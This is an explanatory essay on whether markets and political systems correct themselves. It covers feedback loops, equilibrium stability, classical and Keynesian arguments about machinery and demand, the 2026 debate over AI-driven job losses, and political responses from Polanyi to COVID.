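# Arguments that social systems must correct themselves, and where they have failed to

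## What it means for a social system to correct itself

A self-correction claim is the claim that a social system pushed out of balance will return to a workable state without anyone having to ensure it. People make such claims about both markets and governments. For example, the IMF's *Why the Global Order Failed* (2026), a review of a book by the economist Eswar Prasad, gives "Democracy is self-correcting" as one of the tenets on which the old world order rested.

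In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the claim usually concerns consumer demand. If machines took all the jobs, nobody would earn a wage, and people without wages could not buy the products, so the machines will not take all the jobs. George Malandrakis, in *Peopleless economy?*, sets out this reasoning in full in order to reject it, including its reassuring conclusion, "Therefore, we will not be replaced." The pseudonymous forum writer cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, calls it a fallacy because AI companies could buy from one another, though whether an economy needs human buyers is a separate dispute. A column from Senator Sanders's office, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, starts from the same question but draws the opposite conclusion, that buyers will run short unless the wider public gets a share of the gains from AI, and so the public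 should get one.

The same worry about missing customers therefore supports both the view that nothing needs doing and the view that somebody must act. People who hold these views disagree about whether anything will respond to the danger unprompted.

The reassuring argument about machines and wages has a general form: if a process continued, the system would fail, so the process will not continue. The conclusion does not follow, because systems sometimes do fail. The argument also needs a mechanism that stops the process before the system fails, rather than through the failure itself. Similarly, one could argue that a woman will eat because she would starve if she stopped. That is usually a safe prediction, because hunger comes weeks before starvation and there is food in the cupboard. In a famine, people feel the same hunger but starve because they cannot get enough food.

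Herbert Stein, an American economist who advised President Nixon, gave the argument its best-known form: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." Stein (1997) explains that Stein's Law arose in a discussion of the balance-of-payments deficit, as a reply to people who think that steps must be taken to stop whatever cannot last. The law is true almost by definition. But a household that spends more than it earns may stop because it trims its budget or because the bank takes the house, and the law holds either way. The law doesn't determine when the stop will come or how much damage it will do. Anyone who takes it as a reason to do nothing is also assuming that the stop will come early and be fairly gentle.

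John Maynard Keynes found a gap of this kind in the economics of the 1930s, in a 1934 BBC talk that the blog Ecological Headstand (2011) reprints. People spend part of any extra income and save the rest. Suppose a country earns 100 and spends 80 of it on consumption. Businesses must then find it worthwhile to build 20 of new capital goods, or goods go unsold and the income of 100 does not last. Economists who held that the system adjusts itself were relying on the interest rate to move just enough to bring about that 20 of investment. Keynes called this "pure assumption". He accepted a large part of the established doctrine as broadly correct, but he objected that nobody had given a reason to believe the interest rate behaves this way, and that a moderate amount of observation showed it did not.

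### Feedback

Self-correction always works through some kind of feedback, a loop in which a change has effects that act back on it. In negative feedback the effects oppose the change. When a room with a thermostat gets colder, the heating comes on, then goes off once the temperature recovers. In positive feedback the effects enlarge the change. Shoppers who hear that toilet paper is running out buy extra, which empties the shelves and sends more shoppers out to buy extra.

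Self-correction is negative feedback in the engineering sense, where "negative" means that the feedback opposes a change, whether or not the result is welcome. Popular writing often uses the term for the opposite, feedback that amplifies a change. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a widely shared February essay about layoffs that feed on themselves, calls its imagined spiral "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". The spiral is a positive loop, and the brake it lacks would be a negative one. Fortune (2026) repeated the phrase without comment, and the IMF review also uses "negative feedback loops" to mean a vicious circle.

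Markets have both kinds of loop. In *Economics of the Crisis and the Crisis of Economics*, the Swedish economist Axel Leijonhufvud (2011) describes the two negative loops of the introductory textbook. When the supply of a good exceeds demand, its price falls and the two quantities move closer together. When the last unit costs more to make than buyers will pay for it, producers cut output until cost and price meet. Leijonhufvud thinks we can safely trust these loops for any single produced good.

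Finance worries him far more. A small loss can make a heavily indebted bank insolvent, so it sells assets to pay down its debts. Its sales lower asset prices, which weakens other banks that hold similar assets, and they start selling too. By his rough figures, losses of about $235 billion on risky American mortgages preceded a loss of some $6 trillion in American income over the first two years of the recession. He gives these figures only to show their ratio, about 25 to one, which he attributes to several positive feedback loops running together.

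A system can also switch from feedback that corrects a disturbance to feedback that worsens it, even if everyone in it behaves as before. A pilot who is losing height raises the nose, so that the wing meets the air at a steeper angle and produces more lift. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing and raising the nose further reduces lift, so the habit that used to correct the fall now deepens it. J. W. Mason's *A Note on Stall Speed* applies this to Leijonhufvud's "corridor", the range of shocks within which an economy corrects itself and outside which it may not. Even a long record of recoveries inside the corridor is weak evidence about what happens outside it.

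### Equilibrium and stability

An equilibrium is a state that nothing inside the system tends to change. People who argue from equilibrium tend to treat three questions as one: whether such a state exists, whether the system returns to it after a disturbance, and whether it is good for the people living in it.

An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or on top of an upturned one, but after a nudge it returns only to the bottom of the bowl. So a proof that prices exist at which every market would clear does not show that any process leads to them. Leijonhufvud says that economists have proved stability for whole economies only in some special cases "of limited interest", and that his profession extended the presumption of stability from single markets to entire economies largely "on faith".

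A stable resting point also doesn't have to be a pleasant one. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Thomas Schelling (1978) gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it has stopped swinging. He also uses the seating in a hall, which is in equilibrium if no single person can do better by moving to a free seat. People may still dislike the arrangement, and a quite different one might also be an equilibrium.

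Schelling also shows how a whole population can be stuck in a bad state. During a water shortage, every household would be better off if all of them cut back than if none did. But a household that lets its lawn dry out while others keep using water mostly saves water for strangers to wash their cars with, so each does best by continuing to use water as long as the others do. Schelling calls this an inefficient equilibrium. Households cannot escape it by adjusting individually, so they have to organise an agreement with some means of enforcement.

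The same can hold for an economy. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Keynes explained in the *General Theory* how a country could end up in "a low-level equilibrium with massive unemployment" for long periods. A small disturbance might well leave such an economy in that state.

### What a working correction needs

A social system that corrects itself needs a signal that it is off balance and someone or something that responds by pushing it back toward balance. The response has to be quick enough, and strong enough to outweigh whatever is widening the imbalance.

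In the argument about jobs and shoppers, the signal that should prompt correction comes late and may prompt the wrong response. A firm that replaces a worker with software saves the whole wage and loses only the small part the worker spent on its goods, so the replacement is profitable for that firm. The signal comes when enough firms have done this that sales fall everywhere. But firms commonly respond to weak sales by cutting costs, which here could mean replacing more workers. A government might act instead, in response to unemployment figures or angry voters, and at its own pace.

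Economists who expect a system to correct itself usually name a mechanism. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht points to prices, because more supply lowers them and lower prices bring out more buyers. Josh Hendrickson's *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) flatly rejects the fear that machines will do everything, on the basis of comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialise in whatever requires them to give up the least other output, even if a rival is better at everything. Both arguments identify what would do the correcting, but they can be right about its direction and still leave open how strong and how fast it would be.

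Whether a negative loop can close a gap depends on its strength relative to the positive loop it opposes. If a positive loop widens a gap by 10% in each period and a negative loop narrows it by 6%, the correction is real and observable, but the gap still grows by 4% a period and doubles in about 18 periods.

The effect of speed is less intuitive, because a late correction can be worse than a weak one. Suppose a system is 100 units from its balance point and each period's correction removes 1.2 times the gap, which makes the system overshoot slightly. If each correction is based on the current gap, the overshoot does no harm, and the gap goes from 100 to −20, then 4, then −0.8. Now suppose the same correction is based on the previous period's gap, as when a ministry works from last year's statistics. The gap starts at 100 and is still 100 when the first correction arrives.

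| Period | Gap if the correction acts at once | Gap if it acts on the previous period's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −116 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 191 |

By period 3 the gap has already closed and gone slightly negative, to −20, but the correction is still based on the previous period's gap of 100, so it subtracts another 120. The same error recurs in later periods on a larger scale. Solely because of this delay, the swings keep growing, with peaks of −140, 191, −255 and 333, and never settle.

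More generally, a correction that acts at once settles the system if its strength, the share of the gap it removes each period, is below 2. With a delay of one period the limit falls to 1, and with a delay of two it falls to about 0.62. A weaker correction can therefore tolerate a longer delay. At a strength of 0.3 and a delay of one period, the gap goes 100, 100, 70, 40, 19, 7, 1. But the gap also stays large for longer, and the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a bank or government far from balance for several periods could collapse before the correction arrives.

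### Three strengths of the claim

"The system corrects itself" can mean that it tends to, that it must, or that it does so and ends well.

The modest claim is that a system tends to correct itself, and careful defenders of markets often claim no more than that. The self-adjusting school described in the talk on Ecological Headstand allowed for "creaks and groans and jerks", and expected the economy to right itself only if nobody interfered and "if the action of change and chance is not too rapid". Albrecht, in the Economic Forces piece, also grants that panics and downward spirals happen, but he holds that damping is the default and that anyone who predicts a spiral should explain specifically what overrides it.

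"We will not be replaced" depends on the stronger claim that a social system must correct itself. A hundred recoveries would not prove that claim, and a single system that never recovered would refute it. The recoveries would still support the weaker claim, that social systems tend to correct themselves, despite the one exception.

Whether a correction ends well depends on how people fared and on what counts as the same system. Stein, who is often cited in support of waiting, wrote that capitalism survived its crisis, but that the capitalism that survived "was not the capitalism of 1929". An apparent recovery may therefore be a different system replacing the old one.

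Four positions follow. The confident position is that correction is inevitable and will leave people in an acceptable state. The fatalist position is that correction is inevitable but may leave people far worse off, as with Schelling's hanged man. The conditional position is that systems usually correct themselves, but a shock that is too large or too fast can overwhelm them. The sceptical position is that nothing reliably brings a system back, and that those that recovered were deliberately rescued or lucky.

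## The claim that markets restore balance

Economists have worked out the self-correction claim in more detail than anyone else. The classical economists asked what happens after a shock, such as a machine that puts people out of work, and argued that wages, interest rates and the prices of goods should change in response. In their account, each change sets off a negative feedback loop that counteracts the shock. One loop can compensate for another, so the argument can hold even if wages respond slowly.

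### Production as the source of demand

In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, Jean-Baptiste Say argued that people buy goods with what they earn from selling their own. When a weaver can't sell his cloth, he lacks other people's products to exchange for it, though he complains that money is scarce. The farmer who buys cloth pays with money he got for his grain, so he buys plenty after a good harvest and nothing after a failed one. Money only carries value from one sale to the next. Say added that sellers soon spend the money they receive, since it may lose value. Each new product therefore opens a market for others "to the full extent of its own value".

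On this view, a glut of one good comes with a shortage of another. Producers of the scarce good earn unusually high profits, which attract labour and capital until the imbalance closes. Say thought English goods flooded Brazil because Brazil produced too little to pay for them. He wrote that one trade would "seldom" outpace all the rest if governments left production free. He was describing a tendency, but later writers turned it into the more absolute slogan "supply creates its own demand".

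When machines replace workers, it matters who owns the product. A weaver who loses his job to a power loom is like the farmer whose crop failed, because he has nothing to sell. Say's law implies that somebody can afford the loom's cloth, but that person may be the loom's owner. Defenders of markets need further arguments to show that the weaver will find work again.

### Wages and interest rates

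Markets are said to restore balance partly through wages. When machines displace workers, more people compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall. Employers then hire for work that wasn't worth paying for before, and machines lose part of their cost advantage. Hiring should continue until everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. David Ricardo wrote in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that machinery and labour are in constant competition, and that employers often cannot use machines until wages rise. Keynes denied that this adjustment works for a whole economy, because lower wages also leave workers with less to spend.

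Brian Albrecht applies the argument to AI in Economic Forces. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. To provide the care a person provides in an hour, the AI must give up coding that would take a person ten hours, while the person gives up only one hour of coding. People therefore have the comparative advantage in care. Albrecht accepts that their wages may fall, but sees this as the adjustment that keeps them competitive.

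His numbers also put a ceiling on the wage. An AI can do an hour of the carer's work in a tenth of an hour, so no employer will pay the carer more than that AI time costs. The carer can earn up to $20 an hour if AI time rents for $200 an hour, but at most $2 if it rents for $20. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to do, but their wage depends on how scarce AI time is.

Falling interest rates are another way markets could restore balance. Suppose a machine shifts income from workers, who spend nearly all they earn, to owners, who save much of theirs. Shops lose sales. But the owners' savings flow into banks and bond markets, so there is more money to lend and interest rates fall. A warehouse that would lose money if its builder borrowed at 6% may be profitable at 3%. Builders borrow and hire until investment has replaced the lost consumption. In his 1934 talk, Keynes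 objected that nobody had shown that rates fall far enough for this to happen.

### Cheaper goods and new wants

The most popular version of the market argument depends on cheaper goods. In the late nineteenth century, nearly half of Americans worked on farms, and food took more than 40% of disposable income. Farming now employs roughly 1% of Americans, and food takes about 12% of income. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2024), economists at Boston Consulting Group, use this history in *Why AI will not lead to a world without work* to illustrate how technology cuts costs, competition turns lower costs into lower prices, households spend what they save on other things, and the sellers of those things hire people. The American economy has added 120 million jobs over the past 80 years, while machines took over one kind of work after another.

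Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz acknowledge ways their argument could fail. A firm with a monopoly on the technology would not have to lower its prices, and households could save their gains instead of spending them, though Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz think this unlikely. They also consider the case in which machines can meet all the new demand too, and answer that humans would then enjoy "unparalleled prosperity" even without jobs. But their argument relied on new employment to provide income, and they offer no other way for people without work or capital to get money.

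Ricardo had long believed a version of the same argument. If a machine quadruples the output of stockings and demand only doubles, stocking makers lose their jobs, but the capital that employed them still exists and its owner will use it to make something else. He agreed with Adam Smith that people want only so much food, but that their desire for comforts and ornaments has no limit. In the chapter "On Machinery" he wrote that he had changed his mind about how machinery affects workers.

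In his numerical example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. Each year his workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so they produce a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ people. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to regret the machine, but the fund for hiring labour has fallen by 58%.

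Ricardo thought the loss could be temporary. He argued that cheaper goods let the capitalist save more out of the same profit, and that these savings add to capital each year until the demand for labour may be as great as before. He also thought that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of pulling capital out of existing jobs. So one of the founders of the classical case held that correction was likely but could follow a period of real distress, and that workers had reason to fear machines.

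### New tasks

Cheaper goods raise employment only if people make some of what customers buy next. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, so that making a shirt includes designing, weaving, accounting and selling. A machine that takes over weaving displaces weavers, which always lowers labour's share of the industry's income. It also cuts costs, and as output grows firms need more people for the remaining tasks. That gain can be too small to offset the displacement. One of the paper's examples is automated customer service, a "so-so" technology that replaces people without saving much.

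Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that labour kept its place over the long run because, while some inventions automated work, others created new tasks that people do better than machines. Prices contribute to this "reinstatement effect", since firms gain less from automating where labour is cheap and have more reason to develop work for people. In American agriculture, labour's share of income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. In industry it rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories created jobs for machinists, engineers and clerks.

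Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the two forces for the United States since 1947.

| Effect on labour demand, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement by automation | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement through new tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity growth | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Resulting growth in total wages per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Small shifts between industries and between labour and capital make up the rest. Reinstatement offset displacement almost exactly for four decades but only half of it over the next three, when the cumulative loss came to about 10% of labour demand. These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain, counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement, and checked the results against separate measures of automation and new tasks. If the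 estimates are roughly right, the balance of the post-war decades did not reflect a general law, and the two economists themselves warn against presuming that technology which raises productivity must raise the demand for labour.

The mechanism also works only if the new tasks suit people. The economist Larry Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, objects that the theory assumes only humans invent new tasks, when AI already helps develop new products such as drugs. Even if people did all the inventing, firms could still give the new tasks to machines. Restrepo has since studied the extreme case himself, in a chapter on an economy where computing systems can complete all relevant work without human input.

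### CitriniResearch and Citadel Securities

All these channels came up in an exchange about AI in February 2026. The essay on self-feeding layoffs by CitriniResearch, which writes for investors, and Alap Shah is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028. It is labelled a scenario, not a prediction. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies with weakening sales buy more AI to protect their margins, and more office workers lose their jobs.

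CitriniResearch contrasts its AI scenario with an ordinary recession, which corrects itself. Overbuilding leads to a slowdown, the slowdown brings lower interest rates, and lower rates bring new building. In the scenario, AI keeps improving, so the cause of the slump never goes away. Weak sales don't stop spending on AI either. A company that once spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall.

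In CitriniResearch's scenario, displaced workers find new jobs at lower wages, as the classical argument predicts, but this does harm. A product manager on $180,000 loses her job and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. She now spends far less, and people like her push down the earnings of existing drivers. Labour's share of national income drops from 56% to 46% in four years. CitriniResearch calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among ordinary consumers. In *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), Axios asked what happens to an economy in which one person's spending is another's income if more of that income goes to owners of capital.

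The best-known reply came from Citadel Securities (2026), a market-making firm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, names Frank Flight as its author. Flight begins with the speed of adoption. Survey data showed that daily use of generative AI at work was fairly stable, and new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Even if AI helps to improve itself, companies must still reorganise and satisfy regulators to adopt it. This is a good argument about the pace of adoption, which matters because slower damage leaves more time for correction. It settles little about how widely AI will eventually be used, since an S-curve can level off at almost any height.

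Flight's next point does describe a negative feedback loop. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing power than firms now use. Rising demand would push up its price, and firms would keep workers wherever computing cost more. CitriniResearch had said that no such natural brake existed. Its strength depends on how much cheaper the AI is to begin with. In CitriniResearch's scenario, an AI agent does the job of a $180,000-a-year manager for $200 a month, so the price of computing would have to rise 75-fold before she was competitive at her old salary. If chip makers and power companies expand supply fast enough, the brake would take effect later and at a lower wage.

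He then turns to human wants. In 1930 Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity grew about as he expected, but people mostly chose to consume more instead of working less. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) goes further, arguing that even if prices were falling fast, which gives people a reason to wait, marvellous new products would tempt them to spend. Both arguments are persuasive about people who have money, but a displaced worker may have endless wants and no means to satisfy them. Say himself wrote that the difficulty lies in supplying the means to consume, "not in stimulating the desire". So endless wants help only if the owners of AI keep finding things to buy, or if other people receive a share of their income.

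### The accounting identity

Flight's most technical argument is that output cannot grow while demand collapses. In the national accounts, output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so when output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Albrecht makes the same point against ghost GDP, arguing that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone, and that income that moves from workers to owners has not vanished.

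Both are right, but the identity holds at every level of output, so it can't be used to predict whether output will be high or low. Suppose firms make goods worth 100 and customers want only 90. Statisticians count the unsold 10 as investment in inventories, so spending equals output at 100. If the firms then cut production to 90, spending equals output again. Kotlikoff gives the example of Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. If they don't trade, each keeps, and in that sense "demands", his or her own product, so supply still equals demand. If neither trusts the other to buy, both may give up and pick wild berries, and supply will still equal demand.

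Flight's charge of contradiction also applies to only part of the scenario. Early on, output grows while consumer spending weakens, which is possible if investment grows enough. By the second quarter of 2027, real output has fallen for two quarters in a row, and the accounts balance at the lower level. Productivity can boom during a slump. If output falls by 5% and hours worked fall by 15%, output per hour rises by about 12%.

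Albrecht's better argument is that CitriniResearch's scenario requires consumption to collapse during a data-centre boom, and that the boom would absorb the owners' savings. In the scenario, the largest technology companies invest $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year. Flight puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, so the scenario adds perhaps $150 billion a year at most. Consumption is about 70% of a $28 trillion economy, so a 1% fall would remove almost $200 billion. On these figures, data centres alone could not offset even that fall, and other investment would have to rise too.

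The market case is more convincing as a claim about purchasing power, and it has support from economists who do not usually trust markets to correct themselves. Paul Krugman, a Keynesian, accepts in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the losers from AI would cut their spending. But he argues that cheaper goods would raise everyone else's real income, and so their spending, and he could think of no case in which technological disruption had caused a general crisis. He allows one exception, when the losers carry heavy debts and must cut their spending much more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for this, though much of CitriniResearch's memo describes such a case, with risky corporate loans going bad and laid-off professionals struggling with their mortgages. Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that without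 an explicit model nobody can tell why the memo's imagined economy crashes.

### A model of collapsing demand

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* by Alex Imas had supplied such a model about a month earlier. He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, so the workers move to the coconut groves and may end up better off. Then machines take over the groves too. The workers now earn nothing, and the owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so the machines produce 200 units when they could produce 10,000.

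In the formal version, firms produce whatever people will buy. Consumption has a baseline part, which does not depend on current income, and a part that rises with income. Workers spend 0.90 of each extra unit of income and owners spend 0.20. Before advanced AI, labour's share of income is 0.60, so the economy as a whole spends this much of each extra unit:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

Baseline consumption is 38. That spending becomes somebody's income, 0.62 of which is spent again, and so on in shrinking rounds. The total is the baseline divided by the share that leaks away in each round:

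38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Now AI cuts labour's share to 0.05 and prices fall by 30%. People already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. The economy spends 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235 of each extra unit, and output becomes:

40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

GDP falls by nearly half although the economy could produce far more than before. Most of the result depends on how much baseline consumption responds to lower prices. With the same spending habits, the formula gives the labour share needed to keep GDP at 100:

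| Baseline consumption after AI | Labour share needed to keep GDP at 100 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.29 |
| 70 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0 |

If cheap goods and new products roughly double baseline consumption, GDP does not fall even if workers earn nothing. But if people are nearly satisfied already, even a slight fall in labour's share shrinks the economy. With baseline consumption up by 5%, as in Imas's example, CitriniResearch's drop in labour's share from 0.56 to 0.46 would cut GDP by about 10%.

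This simple version leaves out investment, so it rules out the interest-rate channel by assumption. Imas adds investment in an extended model, where it starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to hold GDP at 100 after the shock. Firms have little reason to build that much capacity without customers for what it would produce. Interest rates would have to fall very low to persuade them, and there is a limit to how far rates can fall. Output then drops to about 37, lower than in the simple version, because firms that expect weak sales also cut investment. The argument that a slump won't happen therefore depends on there being enough profitable things to build at an interest rate the economy can reach.

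Imas also describes a model by Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the danger is too little saving. Young programmers compete with code written by earlier generations, so their wages fall. The young do the saving in this economy, so investment falls too. In one simulation, income first rises by 7.8%, then settles 4.2% below its starting level, with wages down 25%. If people could save forever, scarce capital would earn a higher return and so attract more saving. In this model, a higher return doesn't restore saving because the young have less to save. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

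Imas doubts that advanced AI will shrink the economy. He expects labour's share to fall gradually and less far, because people will keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence, personal trust or legal responsibility. Given the table, that is reassuring only if baseline consumption also grows substantially. He thinks it will, because new products create new demand. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and wealthy owners may want to pay for AI companions or life extension. New products would also give firms a reason to invest the owners' savings. But he warns that GDP growth is a poor measure of welfare, and that people who lose their main income could suffer badly while the economy expands.

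His remaining reason is that he expects public pressure to bring more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a sovereign wealth fund before GDP begins to fall. He recommends a fund like Alaska's, with shares that citizens cannot sell. Flight also expects democracies to change their taxes, spending and regulation if displacement threatens, and he lists "no fiscal response" among the conditions for a lasting slump. Smith similarly claims in the subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it".

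For the worst cases, then, the market claim is partly a prediction about governments. CitriniResearch disputes that prediction too. The American government collects most of its revenue from wages and salaries, so in the scenario its receipts run 12% below forecast just as more people need help. Congress is still arguing about two rescue plans when the memo ends.

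## The claim that politics and public alarm will force a response

Flight, Imas and Smith all turn to governments when markets don't recover by themselves. They expect voters to notice the damage and politicians to respond. This is also a self-correction claim, in which fear and anger prompt the correction, as prices do in a market. Harm alarms people, they vote, strike or change their habits, and the pressure grows until somebody deals with the cause. Historians and political scientists have found this loop in many places, as well as places where it was slow, too weak or missing.

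### The double movement

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the classic account in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that nineteenth-century governments tried to treat labour, land and money as ordinary goods, which they are not. Workers, for example, are not produced for sale and can't be stored until the price recovers. Markets of this kind hurt people, who then look for protection. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the push against it a "double movement".

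Britain's Poor Law of 1834 set out to end relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, which drove them onto the labour market. In 1847, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. Polanyi noticed that Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Germany and republican France all passed similar laws on factories, public health and insurance, though their governments shared no ideology. He inferred that politicians had deliberately built the free market, while protective laws arose piecemeal and unplanned wherever markets did damage.

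The theory predicts resistance from many quarters, but not how long it will take or whether it will succeed. In 1807 about 130,000 cotton weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage, and the House of Commons rejected the idea the following year. Their earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week to about 6 by the early 1830s. The weavers had organised, and everybody in Parliament could know of their distress, but few weavers could vote.

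Polanyi didn't expect the reaction to end well, either. In his account, tariffs, unions and central banks stopped prices and wages from moving as the gold standard required, and the deadlock that followed helped bring fascism to power. He saw fascism, the New Deal and Soviet planning as different ways out of the same breakdown. So although his theory gives good reason to expect a reaction, it offers very little assurance that the reaction will be welcome.

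Karl Polanyi was wrong to think in 1944 that the free-market experiment was over. From the late 1970s governments deregulated finance and weakened unions, so even a successful countermovement, his term for society's drive for protection from markets, can be reversed. In *A Triple Movement?* (2013), the philosopher Nancy Fraser asked why no comparable drive had formed after the crash of 2008. Her explanations included weaker unions and capital that had moved beyond the control of national governments.

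### Opinion as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a more measurable loop in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). Few voters know how much their country spends on defence, but most can say whether they want more or less than they have now. Wlezien wrote this as

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of a policy the public wants, P is the amount it gets, and R is the demand for more that pollsters pick up. When the government raises P, R falls, even if nobody's ideal has changed. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence. By 1985, after Ronald Reagan's military build-up, fewer than one in five did.

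Politicians must also respond to R for the loop to work. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada and found both halves of the loop in all three. It worked best on issues that voters follow closely, such as health and defence.

This feedback worked poorly where voters paid little attention and where several levels of government shared a task, which makes it hard to tell who has done what. Some policies even reverse the feedback. Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security gave older Americans both the means and a reason to take part in politics, and that they then defended and enlarged the program.

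In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the American government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes. They found that the preferences of the average citizen had almost no independent influence once they allowed for those of the affluent and of organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence. But if Gilens and Page are even partly right, the public can judge a problem accurately without the government acting on it.

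A working thermostat also brings policy only to the level that people want, which may not be the level that keeps them safe. Because visible action reduces demand for more, a weak measure with a lot of publicity could reduce public pressure too soon, just as a thermostat beside a radiator switches off the heating while the rest of the house is cold.

### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the Swedish philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters regularly overlook reactions like these, picturing people sleepwalking into a disaster they will work hard to avoid. He called this error sleepwalk bias.

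One of his examples is Karl Marx, who thought the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution. In Germany, Bismarck brought in sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Another is the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many machines would have read 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before the deadline.

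Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also slide between predicting a disaster and warning of what will happen "unless appropriate action is taken", so a list of prophecies that didn't come true includes some warnings that worked.

Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*, had proposed a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert rejected so strong a claim. He thought people do sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than others expect. He considered this bias in people's expectations one reason among several for adjusting a forecast, and one that other considerations could outweigh. He also warned that optimism can defeat itself, because people who trust others to act may do less themselves.

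The examples are weaker than they look. Adams's list begins with Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outrun food. But Malthus held that hunger and disease would keep numbers down if later marriage didn't, so he was describing a terrible correction. Countries such as Italy prepared much less for the year 2000 bug and had few serious failures, so it is hard to say how much of the repair work was necessary. Russia's rulers failed to avert the 1917 revolution, and several great fisheries collapsed while the people who lived off them watched.

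Anyone can collect cases on either side, but a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble because people remember the spectacular ones. Schubert more usefully suggests that forecasters don't distinguish enough between situations. People are more likely to sleepwalk into disaster when they can't see the danger in time, or can't do much about it once they see it.

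### The COVID example

*Always Account for Adaptation*, a 2026 essay, applies the same idea to AI, using COVID as its model. In early March 2020 the essayist was stocking up in a Helsinki supermarket. The bean shelf was full, and Finland's prime minister was in the cheese aisle without a mask. It seemed that Western countries would let the disease spread. A week later the shelf was empty, and soon most governments had acted, clumsily and rather late. The essayist concludes that societies adapt to a new danger, and that much of the burden it brings will come from adapting.

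The claim about behaviour is well supported. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare American shops in neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, mostly because people chose to stay away; legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points.

The death toll is less reassuring. In March 2020 modellers at Imperial College London projected about 2.2 million deaths in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The American count passed one million in May 2022 and the British count passed 200,000 that summer, so the response, including the vaccines that arrived in December 2020, probably prevented many deaths. But the essayist now considers the fear of "killing millions" largely mistaken, although the World Health Organization estimates that there were 14.9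 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

The response to COVID also looked better from Helsinki than it would have from the United States. Finland recorded roughly 600 COVID deaths in 2020, or about 110 per million people, while the United States recorded around 350,000, or more than 1,000 per million.

Much depended on timing. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, Italy locked down nationally on 9 March, and Britain followed on 23 March. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. The British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or nearly half. The reduction might have been larger if many people hadn't already begun to keep their distance.

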